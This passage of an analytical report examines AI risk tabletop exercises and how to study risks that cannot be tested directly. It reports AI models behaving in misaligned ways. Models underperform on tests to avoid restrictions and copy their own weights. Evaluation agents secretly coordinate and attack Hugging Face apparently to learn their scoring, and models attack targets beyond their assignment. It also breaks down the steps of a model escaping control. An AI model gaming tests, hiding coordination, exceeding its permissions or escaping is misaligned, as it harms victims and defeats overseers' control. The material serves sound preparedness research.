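Likelihood matters again when officials decide what to fund. Suppose a system of night-time contacts costs £2 million a year and would prevent £500 million of damage if a model escaped. It is worth buying if the annual chance of an escape is above 0.4 per cent, and both officials think the chance is higher than that. A more elaborate shutdown system that costs £50 million a year and prevents the same damage is worth buying only if the chance is above 10 per cent, so the two officials would disagree about it as they did before the exercise.

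Agreeing on the facts can also suppress useful objections. A security engineer may doubt that anyone could start a model on 400 machines without the cloud company noticing much earlier than in the scenario. Organisers usually ask her to play along, because the session can't continue if players keep disputing its premise. But her objection may be the most useful thing anyone says that day, so the organisers should write it down and return to it afterwards.

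### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND researchers expect US policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises and specific incidents rather than through rules made in advance, so they run "Day After" exercises to learn what a government would wish it had prepared. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux, et al., 2025) describes four runs of one exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025.

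Each run lasted two hours, and players didn't need to prepare. They acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Players represented the interests of their assigned office but didn't have to imitate anyone who had held it.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their goals,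 and they don't communicate.

Smith and colleagues report the themes of the discussions, not votes or final decisions. Before the disclosure, players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
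| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The government can't easily prepare to fight China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for help with a rogue AI, so players in every run wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. They also wanted to know which machines to shut down, so that they wouldn't have to shut down all of them. They doubted that the government could do either. Many of the robots might be imported, so a shutdown could require help from foreign as well as American manufacturers.

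Players also looked for "no-regret" responses, steps they would take whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps could still cause regret in Savage's sense. Isolating a data centre, for example, could cut off hospitals and banks for no benefit if the attack came from somewhere else.

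After the disclosure, players in all four runs wanted to attack the AI agents and to cooperate with other countries, including China. They weren't sure how to attack the agents, and their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. To cooperate with China, they wanted a private channel to Beijing that officials had set up before any crisis. They also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, because they thought the existing ones might be beyond recovery. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

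In two runs, players argued about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. In one run, players noticed that the AI agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks too. Nearly everything the committee wanted to do required coordinating with companies and allies, so without secure communications most of the plan would fail.

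The players' pessimism partly reflects how the researchers set up the exercise. They placed it 12 to 18 months in the future but told players to assume that technology, politics and known vulnerabilities were much like today's unless the scenario specified otherwise. AI agents capable of seizing factories around the world therefore faced defenders with roughly present-day tools. In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI. Assuming present-day conditions is reasonable for finding out what the government lacks now, but it is a poor basis for predicting who would win.

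The disclosure also removed the uncertainty that players had found hardest to handle. In a real crisis, officials might have only a disputed intelligence assessment that AI agents were probably responsible, and have to use it to decide whether to confront China or ask for its help. A third turn in which the attribution proved wrong would test whether players had kept both options open.

### Games about misuse

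The Robot Insurgency is one of many such exercises. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that its AGI centre has run hundreds. In 2026 RAND published a synthesis of 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios. Two concerned energy, in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula, one concerned business and civil society, and the other two were called "Cyber Surprise" and "Remote Control". RAND looked for preparations that would help if technical control, economic stability and social legitimacy broke down, so the synthesis covers more than AI systems escaping human control. If players ask for the same capability in several scenarios, the details of a single scenario can't explain why. Comparing scenarios is therefore more informative than repeating one, although all five came from the same research programme.

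*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's main game about biological misuse. In ten exercises, 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, while several governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Designing the virus and racing for weapons are misuse, but the pandemic itself is an accident. Such misuse can therefore kill large numbers of people even if nobody plans an attack.

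Players disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only made existing threats worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might abuse them. Their highest priority, however, was better outbreak surveillance and earlier warning. This choice makes sense for a divided group, because an early-warning system can detect a new virus whether or not AI helped make it, and would also help in a natural pandemic. Robot Insurgency players had less common ground, because the allies they wanted depended on who the attacker was.

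European officials faced a case closer to the water attack. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had public funding and support. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights that anyone could download and run. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but that was no longer enough to stop the attacks.

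Even after officials agreed on the facts, they spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis or an operational problem for the usual agencies, and this delayed their response. They concluded that governments should agree beforehand on thresholds, which act as signposts for emergencies. Agreement is much easier before anyone knows which minister a threshold will reflect badly on. For the water attack, a government might decide to convene ministers if 100,000 households are without water for a day (the figures are invented).

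The government in the FlowGPT scenario also faced embarrassment, because acting against the developer meant admitting that it had backed a company it couldn't supervise. Officials had to rely on the developer's account of the risks because they had no independent way to test the model. They suggested that governments use public funding and contracts to get better information from developers. The government's conflict of interest could delay a response as much as any technical problem, but security engineers writing a threat scenario might easily have left it out.

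### Racing in *Intelligence Rising*

RAND's players act as one government responding to a crisis, whereas rival teams in the tabletop game *Intelligence Rising* can create the crisis themselves. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

In the basic format, two teams represent countries and two represent technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as negotiating a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and decides how to divide its AI research effort. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then determines the outcomes. Research moves along a predefined "technology tree" towards AI that would change society as profoundly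 as farming or the steam engine did.

Teams often split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the side losing the AI race often used military force to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and deception was common even after teams signed them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the theft of model weights or research secrets as one of the most common events across all the games. Good outcomes for humanity almost always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete.

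Planners studying the escaped-model scenario should consider how a race would affect each step. A company that fears losing might postpone security work, and a government might hide an escape from its rivals instead of asking them for help. In an exercise with several teams, one team can discover during play that another has lied to it, which can't happen when a single committee discusses these possibilities.

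The evidence for how often each pattern occurred is weak. Three facilitators, who had also helped design the game, listed their observations separately and then grouped them in a discussion led by a colleague. They had written records on the standard form for only 17 of the 43 games, although client reports also covered about a quarter of the games. No one counted how many times each pattern occurred, so "often" means that it stood out to three experienced facilitators.

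Running the games also changed the facilitators' views. They became much more worried about a race leading to war, and more willing to accept China "winning" if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. This suggests that repeated play can change people's minds, but it does not suggest that their new views are more accurate.

### A day of extreme futures in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five futures for 2030 and the policy ideas that came out of the workshop.

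The organisers used three axes: how fast AI's capabilities grow (five positions), whether humans can control the systems (two), and how many developers are at the frontier (three). They chose five of the 30 combinations: a stall in progress, a "precarious precipice" of advanced but mostly controllable AI, and three futures with artificial superintelligence (ASI), which vastly exceeds human abilities. Several rivals control ASIs in the first of these futures, only one actor does in the second, and nobody can in the third.

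Cass-Beggs and da Mota preferred extreme futures because these are harder to handle and governments tend to neglect them. They chose controllable versions of the slower futures, partly because less capable AI seems easier to control. As a result, the set has no future in which an AI model well short of superintelligence escapes, although the precarious precipice scenario includes a gradual loss of human influence. GO-Science's scenarios for 2030 nearly omit such an escape too.

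Assumptions about how powerful the AI is also shape the advice. In the uncontrolled future, it is most likely too late to stop an ASI once it can outthink humanity, so prevention is far more attractive than emergency response. One resulting recommendation is that nobody should develop AGI or ASI until a legitimate process has judged the global risk tolerable. RAND's players faced AI agents that were dangerous but perhaps beatable, and asked for ways to isolate and attack them. Although both exercises concern a loss of control, a government could reasonably fund treaties after the first and shutdown equipment after the second.

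Before the workshop, the Ottawa participants received a background paper containing the scenarios and an analysis of their implications. This probably saved time and gave everyone a common vocabulary. It also makes it harder to tell which conclusions the participants reached on their own, especially since the published report combines material from that paper with the discussion.

### Rehearsals inside AI companies

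In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a catastrophic incident. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, the scenarios include a swarm of AI agents escaping a company's test environment and criminals finding new ways to misuse available models. The planning focuses on a cyberattack that disrupts finance, the internet, electricity or water.

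Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who told Axios that the company's scenarios "are not treated as inevitable" and help it prepare for a variety of circumstances. Scenario planners usually take this position, and it is a reasonable one. But several industry insiders also told Axios that they expected a major incident within six to 12 months. That is a forecast, and anyone will be able to check it by October 2027 if people can agree on what counts as major.

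Much of the reported planning concerns how the public and politicians would react. The companies don't expect new regulation to pass under current conditions, but they want to influence the laws that Congress might consider after a disaster. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* adds that the plans include briefing lawmakers before they write legislation in anger, and that Anthropic declined to comment. In the water attack, a government exercise would cover who restores the supply, while a company's might cover what its chief executive should tell Congress. Both are sensible preparations, but the company's wouldn't help restore the supply.

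The coverage also shows how easily people can confuse misuse with loss of control. NDTV attributes a recent attack on South Korean financial organisations to a hacker who allegedly used AI tools. Digital Trends blames "rogue AI agents" for the break-ins at two banks, but also mentions an attacker who used AI tools. RAND's players would have wanted to know which account was right before choosing a response.

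### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Players often leave an exercise with a list of things to fix. It is harder to show that they make better decisions afterwards, and the best-known studies of this are about business and transport planning, not AI.

Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) reports experiments in which business students gave confidence ranges for uncertain quantities. For example, a student might be 90 per cent sure that a price would fall between two figures. The students' ranges generally became wider after they worked with scenarios. This is probably an improvement, because people tend to make such ranges too narrow, so that far fewer than 90 per cent contain the right answer. But ranges can also be so wide that they contain every right answer and still don't help anyone make a decision. The experiments measured the students' judgements and did not measure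 the results of their decisions.

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked transport specialists to judge possible infrastructure investments before and after working through scenarios. The researchers found no consistent change in the specialists' confidence. Support for an investment tended to rise if it was useful in the scenario the specialists had just considered, and fall if it wasn't. After several scenarios, they tended to favour more flexible investments.

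This finding matters for AI exercises because many sessions use only one scenario. Officials who have spent two hours fighting rogue AI agents will probably look more favorably on shutdown switches, whether or not the switches are a good investment overall. Showing the same officials a misuse case, a false alarm and a slow loss of influence might make them prefer staff and powers useful in all three. However, the study measured experts' preferences, and it would take decades to learn whether the flexible investments turned out better.

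Scenario work can also fail completely. In *Confronting Strategic Inertia in a Top Management Team*, Gerard Hodgkinson and George Wright (2002) describe their own unsuccessful attempt to use scenarios with a company's senior managers. During the exercise, the managers faced threats to their existing strategy but saw no acceptable way to respond. Hodgkinson and Wright explain the managers' reaction using the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann's theory that people under such stress avoid the problem by delaying, passing responsibility to others or exaggerating the merits of what they already do.

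This is one case, interpreted by the people who ran the intervention, so it doesn't show how often scenario exercises fail this way. But AI exercises carry the same risk. If ministers learn in the second turn that it is almost too late to do anything, they may conclude that preparation is pointless. Some RAND sessions end with "backcasting", in which players work backwards from the crisis to steps that could have prevented or limited it. This gives them something to do, and is probably worth including whenever a scenario ends badly.

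Tetlock found that imagining a future makes it seem more likely, so organisers shouldn't treat players' alarm at the end of a session as a forecast.

A better test of the AI exercises would randomly assign some teams of officials to play a scenario and others to read a briefing with the same information. Months later, all the teams would face a different crisis, and judges who didn't know which teams had played would score their decisions. Smith and colleagues make no such comparison. Gruetzemacher and colleagues said that evaluations with participants in *Intelligence Rising* would appear separately. Until someone runs such a test, the case for AI exercises depends mainly on whether the gaps they identify are real.

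### Designers who write the crisis

Critics can object that organisers invent an alarming crisis and then report that players were alarmed. *Intelligence Rising* is clearly open to this objection. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments regulate or plan early, and then observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. The rules made this result much more likely, though it isn't entirely circular because players could have avoided it. The facilitators, who also designed the game, acknowledge that they push its stories in particular directions, both openly and without meaning to.

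Organisers can reply that a fire drill also assumes a fire, and nobody treats the drill as evidence that fires are common. This is a good defence of findings that people can check independently, such as missing powers or telephone numbers. It doesn't justify claims about how severe a real crisis would be or how governments would behave in one.

Designers could learn more by varying the crisis. In the second turn of the Robot Insurgency, they could tell half the groups that AI agents were responsible and the other half that a criminal gang was. If both halves asked for secure communications and backup systems, those requests wouldn't depend on the most speculative part of the story. If only the first half wanted electromagnetic pulse weapons, a government would know that the case for them depends on how seriously it takes rogue AI.

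### Who plays

The people who take part aren't a random sample of those who would manage a crisis. Smith and colleagues list the players in each run of the Robot Insurgency:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

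Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. In the third run, nine of the 12 people playing cabinet-level officials were junior analysts. The researchers looked for people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, which probably favoured those who already took the subject seriously. Players came to *Intelligence Rising* largely by word of mouth. All five of its conference games were at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on dangers from AI.

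RAND's researchers wanted participants from a wide range of backgrounds because nobody knows which expertise a new kind of crisis will require. Estimating how most officials would respond would require a representative sample, but finding gaps doesn't, since one lawyer who knows that a legal power doesn't exist can identify a gap that many officials would miss.

Who is missing from an exercise matters more when the aim is to find gaps. RAND's players repeatedly concluded that the government would need help from the companies that make robots, run networks and develop AI. But Smith and colleagues recruited players from government, RAND, universities and think tanks. Someone who works the night shift at a cloud company could have explained what the company can switch off, how quickly, and who must approve it.

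### Forty-three games are not 43 witnesses

A pattern that recurs in these 43 games is less well supported than if the games were independent, because they share rules, facilitators and, to some extent, a social circle. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that their reflections aren't independent, because the facilitators regularly exchanged lessons. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to their scenario as they learned from earlier runs.

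Statisticians can estimate how much such overlap reduces the value of repetition. If the results of any two games have a correlation of ρ, then *n* games provide as much information about the average result as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between games were 0.2 (an invented figure), 43 games would provide about as much evidence as 4.6 independent ones. Even 1,000 games would be equivalent to just under five, because repeating the game can't average out the influence of its design. Five games written by unconnected teams could therefore provide better evidence than another 40 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*.

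Organisations that agree may not have reached their conclusions independently. The European exercises drew on Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Stephen Clare co-wrote both. A government that cited the report and the exercises as separate reasons to worry about criminals misusing open models would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

Repeating an exercise is still useful for finding gaps, because it may be enough for one group to notice a gap. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised ordinary communications. The point is no weaker because the other three groups didn't raise it, and it might never have come up if RAND had stopped after one or two runs.

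### Who pays

Sponsors can influence an exercise without changing its findings, by paying for some scenarios and not others. RAND funded the Robot Insurgency from its own income and from gifts made or recommended by supporters including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who also support work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, and there is no evidence otherwise in the published material, but that assurance doesn't cover how topics are chosen. The researchers say they decided to "lean into" the risk of losing control because people often describe its potential scale as very large.

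Companies have a more direct interest. An AI developer that trains its staff to shape legislation after a disaster has little reason to write a scenario in which the best response is to shut the company down. Governments have interests too. A ministry that had funded a real FlowGPT might prefer an exercise in which foreign criminals were entirely to blame.

Disclosing an exercise's funding helps readers look for bias, but letting people with different views write some of the scenarios would be a more useful safeguard. A sceptic such as Narayanan or Kapoor might write one in which officials mistake an ordinary software fault for a rogue AI and order a shutdown that cuts off hospitals. Players whose exercises always involve a real attack never have a reason to wait, and may come to treat the fastest and most drastic response as the safest.

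## Using scenarios for risks that cannot be tested directly

Researchers cannot test the water attack or the escaped model from beginning to end, but they can test some of the steps. A threat scenario helps them work out what those results mean for the whole event and which steps still depend on judgement.

### Why nobody can run the whole event

Some misuse risks cannot be tested directly because the test itself could cause serious harm. Cutting off a city's water to see whether a gang could do it would be a crime, and making a dangerous virus could start a pandemic. Loss of control cannot be fully tested either, because a responsible experiment must let researchers stop the model, and a model they can stop is still under their control.

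The outcome would also depend on AI systems that don't exist yet and on how people respond. For example, how long an escaped model keeps running depends partly on how quickly cloud companies, police forces and ministers act, and they would probably act differently the second time. Even a safe full-scale trial would therefore be weak evidence about the next event.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In an invented example, a model would break a certain rule in 10 per cent of real tasks, but it recognises four tests in five and never breaks the rule in those. Testers would see it break the rule in only 2 per cent of tests. Running more tests would make that estimate more precise but would not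 bring it closer to 10 per cent.

### A procedure in four stages

Analysts can still examine such an event by working through a threat scenario in stages:

1. They split the scenario into the steps it needs, and note where several routes could achieve the same step.
2. They mark each step as tested, tested by proxy or judged. A test observes the step itself under realistic conditions. A proxy test observes a substitute, such as a simulated company or a harmless virus. A judged step has only expert opinion or analogy behind it.
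3. They give each step an indicator, meaning a result that would change their view of it, and a response that someone has agreed to carry out if that result appears.
4. They revise the marks and responses when evidence arrives, and record which model each result came from and when.

An indicator is a signpost for a single step. The marks describe the kind of evidence, not which way it points, so a step can be tested and the model can have failed at it. Applied to the escaped model, the procedure might produce a table like this, in which the indicators and responses are illustrations:

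| Step | Mark | Indicator | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model tries to copy itself | Tested by proxy | It tries during ordinary work, without prompting | The developer removes its access to its own weights |
| It gets its weights past the developer's security | Judged | Staff smuggle out a dummy file of the same size unnoticed | The developer limits outgoing transfers |
| It obtains servers | Tested by proxy | A model passes a cloud company's identity checks in a supervised trial | Cloud companies make the checks stricter |
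| It runs itself on them | Tested by proxy | A model restarts a copy on unfamiliar machines | The developer tightens limits on unsupervised work |
| It survives attempts to stop it | Judged | In a drill, officials need more than a day to get a test account suspended | The government sets up a night-time contact at each large provider |

Two of these indicators can be measured without a dangerous model. A security team can try to move a large dummy file, and officials can time how long it takes to suspend an account. Such drills are cheap and test the defenders, whose performance matters as much as the model's.

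Whether a study tests a risk directly or only tests a proxy sometimes depends on a detail of its setup. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model copied code and weights to new servers, but the researchers had only presented the weights as its own. The study is good evidence that a model may try to copy itself, but rather poor evidence about whether it could get its actual weights past real security.

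### What a failed step rules out

When a model fails at one step, only the routes that need that step become less likely to succeed. Bengio and colleagues report that models can't reliably pass the identity checks needed to get access to cloud computing. This is an obstacle for a model that tries to open its own account, but not for one that takes over a customer's account or has a human accomplice. If analysts give these three routes independent chances of 10, 5 and 5 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 19 per cent. If tests rule out the first route, the chance falls to just under 10 per cent. It would fall much further if the model couldn't get its weights out of the developer's network, because all three routes need that step.

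Multiplying separate estimates for steps whose success depends on the same factor can make an attack look much harder than it is. Suppose an attack on a water company takes four steps. Half of all companies have weak defences, against which each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and half have strong defences, against which each succeeds 10 per cent. Averaged across all companies, each step succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and multiplying the four rates gives about 6 per cent. The true rate is about 33 per cent, because an attacker who has completed the first step is probably inside a weakly defended company, which raises the chance of completing the second from 50 to 82 per cent.

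Steps can also hinder one another. A conspicuous break-in to the office network may alert the engineers who run the pumps, in which case multiplying the separate estimates overstates the attack's chance of success. In both cases, a test of one step is also evidence about the others, so analysts should revise their estimates for those steps too.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In most scenarios of biological misuse by amateurs, AI helps someone without training do practical laboratory work. Researchers can test this step with harmless materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 76 had ordinary internet access. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,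 without the safety classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone in a real laboratory between June and August 2025, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions for five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). One more success in the first group and one fewer in the second would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4 per cent would succeed with AI and 18.8 per cent without. They calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting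 a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results slightly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate stages. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

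In the same statistical model, the estimated gain for completing the core sequence was about 1.3-fold, not the almost threefold gain obtained by multiplying 1.4 by itself for three core tasks. The gains can't simply be multiplied because the AI models helped more with some tasks than with others, and people who are good at one laboratory task are probably good at the next.

The trial directly tested whether mid-2025 models helped novices with separate laboratory tasks, but it is only a proxy for an attack. The researchers used a harmless virus and provided an equipped laboratory, and participants didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. The trial provides no evidence about whether someone would want to cause a pandemic or whether an amateur could make a pathogen that spreads.

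Newer models could do better. Participants struggled most where the models made mistakes about genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that more recent specialised systems make fewer such mistakes. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Users may also improve. Forty per cent of participants with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so practice alone may not help much.

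The trial also left out skilled actors. A trained biologist might gain more from the same model than a novice does, because she can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. But she also needs less help, and only a separate trial could establish which effect is larger.

Nine people completed the core tasks, five of them without AI. So for a novice with a good laboratory and plenty of time, lack of skill is a serious but not insurmountable obstacle. People with AI were also more likely to start a task. If AI leads more people to try, the danger can grow even if each person's chance of success stays the same, but a trial that pays everyone to try can't measure this effect.

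A government could turn this step into an indicator by funding a repeat of the trial with current models. If the whole range of the pooled estimate were above 1, the agreed response might be stricter screening of people who order certain laboratory materials.

### The 2026 incidents

Some of the best evidence on loss of control came from an accident. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, published in August, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

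METR's independent investigation, also published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

The incident is a precedent for the first steps of an escape. It is also evidence about detection, because the victim made the attack public four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. An analyst who had assumed that OpenAI would notice within hours should revise the last step of the escaped-model scenario as well as the first two.

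However, gaining access to a company's systems is different from keeping it once the developer intervenes. OpenAI could still act against the agents when it knew about them, so the attack was a serious unauthorised action and a failure of oversight, but not a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense. The agents also appear to have broken rules to learn how a test scored them, which is only weak evidence that they would resist shutdown.

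Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three real organisations during evaluations that people had set up incorrectly. An ordinary configuration error can accomplish one of the hardest steps in an escape, though scenario writers tend to focus on what the model does.

The UK AI Security Institute has examined similar behaviour by running a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The Next Web reported in September that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent.

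These runs are a proxy test of whether a model will overstep its instructions when it has the opportunity. Because the filters were off and the targets were simulated, the results do not estimate how often the released version will do so. A model that recognised the simulation might have attacked more or less readily than it would in reality. The reported figures also did not measure whether anyone could stop the model afterwards.

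A modest rate per run can still produce frequent incidents. If runs were independent, ten runs at 29.2 per cent would have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one such attack, and ten at 6.3 per cent would have about a 48 per cent chance. But the July agents shared messages, so they weren't independent. One agent's discovery could have reached hundreds of others, and single-agent runs can't show how such a group behaves.

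The mark for lasting loss of control should therefore stay at "judged". That would change if an agent kept operating for days after its developer revoked its access. A government should decide in advance what it would do on the first day of such an event.

### Putting numbers on a cyberattack

Some researchers go further and estimate the damage for a whole scenario. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model combines four quantities:

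expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If AI raised each of the four quantities by half, the expected damage would increase about fivefold, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1. Small errors multiply in the same way, so if analysts exaggerate AI's effect on all four by the same proportion, perhaps because they inferred all of them from the same test, their estimate of the damage will be off by much more than any single estimate.

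To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues split it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. In their model, the attacker must succeed at every step, but where a step has alternative techniques, one may be enough. They distinguish between an attacker who can try all the alternatives and one who has to choose. They asked experts for one probability covering every use of a method in the attack, rather than a separate one for each use, because an attacker who has moved through a network once may find it easier to do so again.

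The researchers estimated the baseline, the damage to expect without useful AI, from past incidents, official statistics and security companies' reports, and one expert reviewed each risk model. To estimate AI's effect, they ran a Delphi study of one scenario, in which nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each quantity would change if an AI model could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models to play the part of experts, and one human expert looked for implausible values. A computer then drew many random combinations from the estimates to produce a range of possible damage.

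In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimate that AI at its late-2025 level increases the total risk. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The simulated experts tended to predict less damage than the human experts and were more certain, which is worrying when they are used in place of human judgement. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the attacks depend on it.

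Two of the nine scenarios concern critical infrastructure, which includes water systems, but both assume highly capable attackers, ranked fourth on a five-point scale. Murray and colleagues removed combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking infrastructure. That is reasonable given past evidence, but AI might make the water attack realistic for a gang with modest skills, and none of the nine models can show whether it does.

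The biology trial gives another reason for caution about expert estimates. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of people with AI and 12 per cent of those without would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups, and expected AI to help far more than it appeared to. Cybersecurity experts may be better calibrated, since they have more past attacks to learn from. Murray and colleagues give the best argument for publishing these experts' numbers, which is that critics can then identify the exact estimate they dispute. For example, a water engineer can object more easily to a figure for how often attackers reach the pumps than to a rating of "medium risk".

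### Degrees of loss of control

Officials also need to know how serious an event must be before they treat it as a loss of control. The fullest attempt to answer this is Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Apollo Research evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour. In preparing the playbook, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios, which they placed on two axes. Severity covers how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. The scenarios fell into three groups:

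- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, and costs less than the threshold that the US government uses for events of national significance.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a stand-in for severity, plotted the scenarios on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100, and did not estimate likelihoods. They describe the boundaries between the three groups as approximate. The groups are still useful because an official told that a company has "lost control" of a model can ask which of the three the company means. The Hugging Face attack looks like a deviation, at least on persistence.

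The escaped model fits the playbook's three groups less well. Copies of it might survive for years on scattered machines and do little damage. Bengio and colleagues would call that loss of control if nobody could remove the copies. Under the playbook, this case is too persistent to count as a deviation but too mild to count as bounded loss of control. The three groups work best when severity and persistence rise together, and a government shouldn't assume that they always will.

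The preparedness measures don't depend on the labels. Because researchers understand models' capabilities and tendencies poorly, Stix and colleagues focus on conditions that people set from outside, such as where an organisation uses the system, what resources the system can reach, and what it is allowed to do with them. For a coding agent at an AI company, the questions might be whether it needs to read its own weights or have an open internet connection, and who approves a transfer. The playbook also recommends testing against specific threat scenarios, monitoring, and emergency plans that officials can easily put into effect.

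Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. Each change to the systems or their uses would then bring another chance of such a malfunction, so they consider it highly unlikely that a loss of control threat would never arise. This doesn't prove that disaster is inevitable, because the risk over time depends on how quickly safeguards improve. With a constant annual chance of 1 per cent, the probability of at least one disaster in a century is about 63 per cent. If the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the probability stays below 2 per cent over any period. The argument is strong if the risk stays roughly level or grows, and the playbook gives plausible reasons to expect growth, including commercial pressure to give AI systems wider access.

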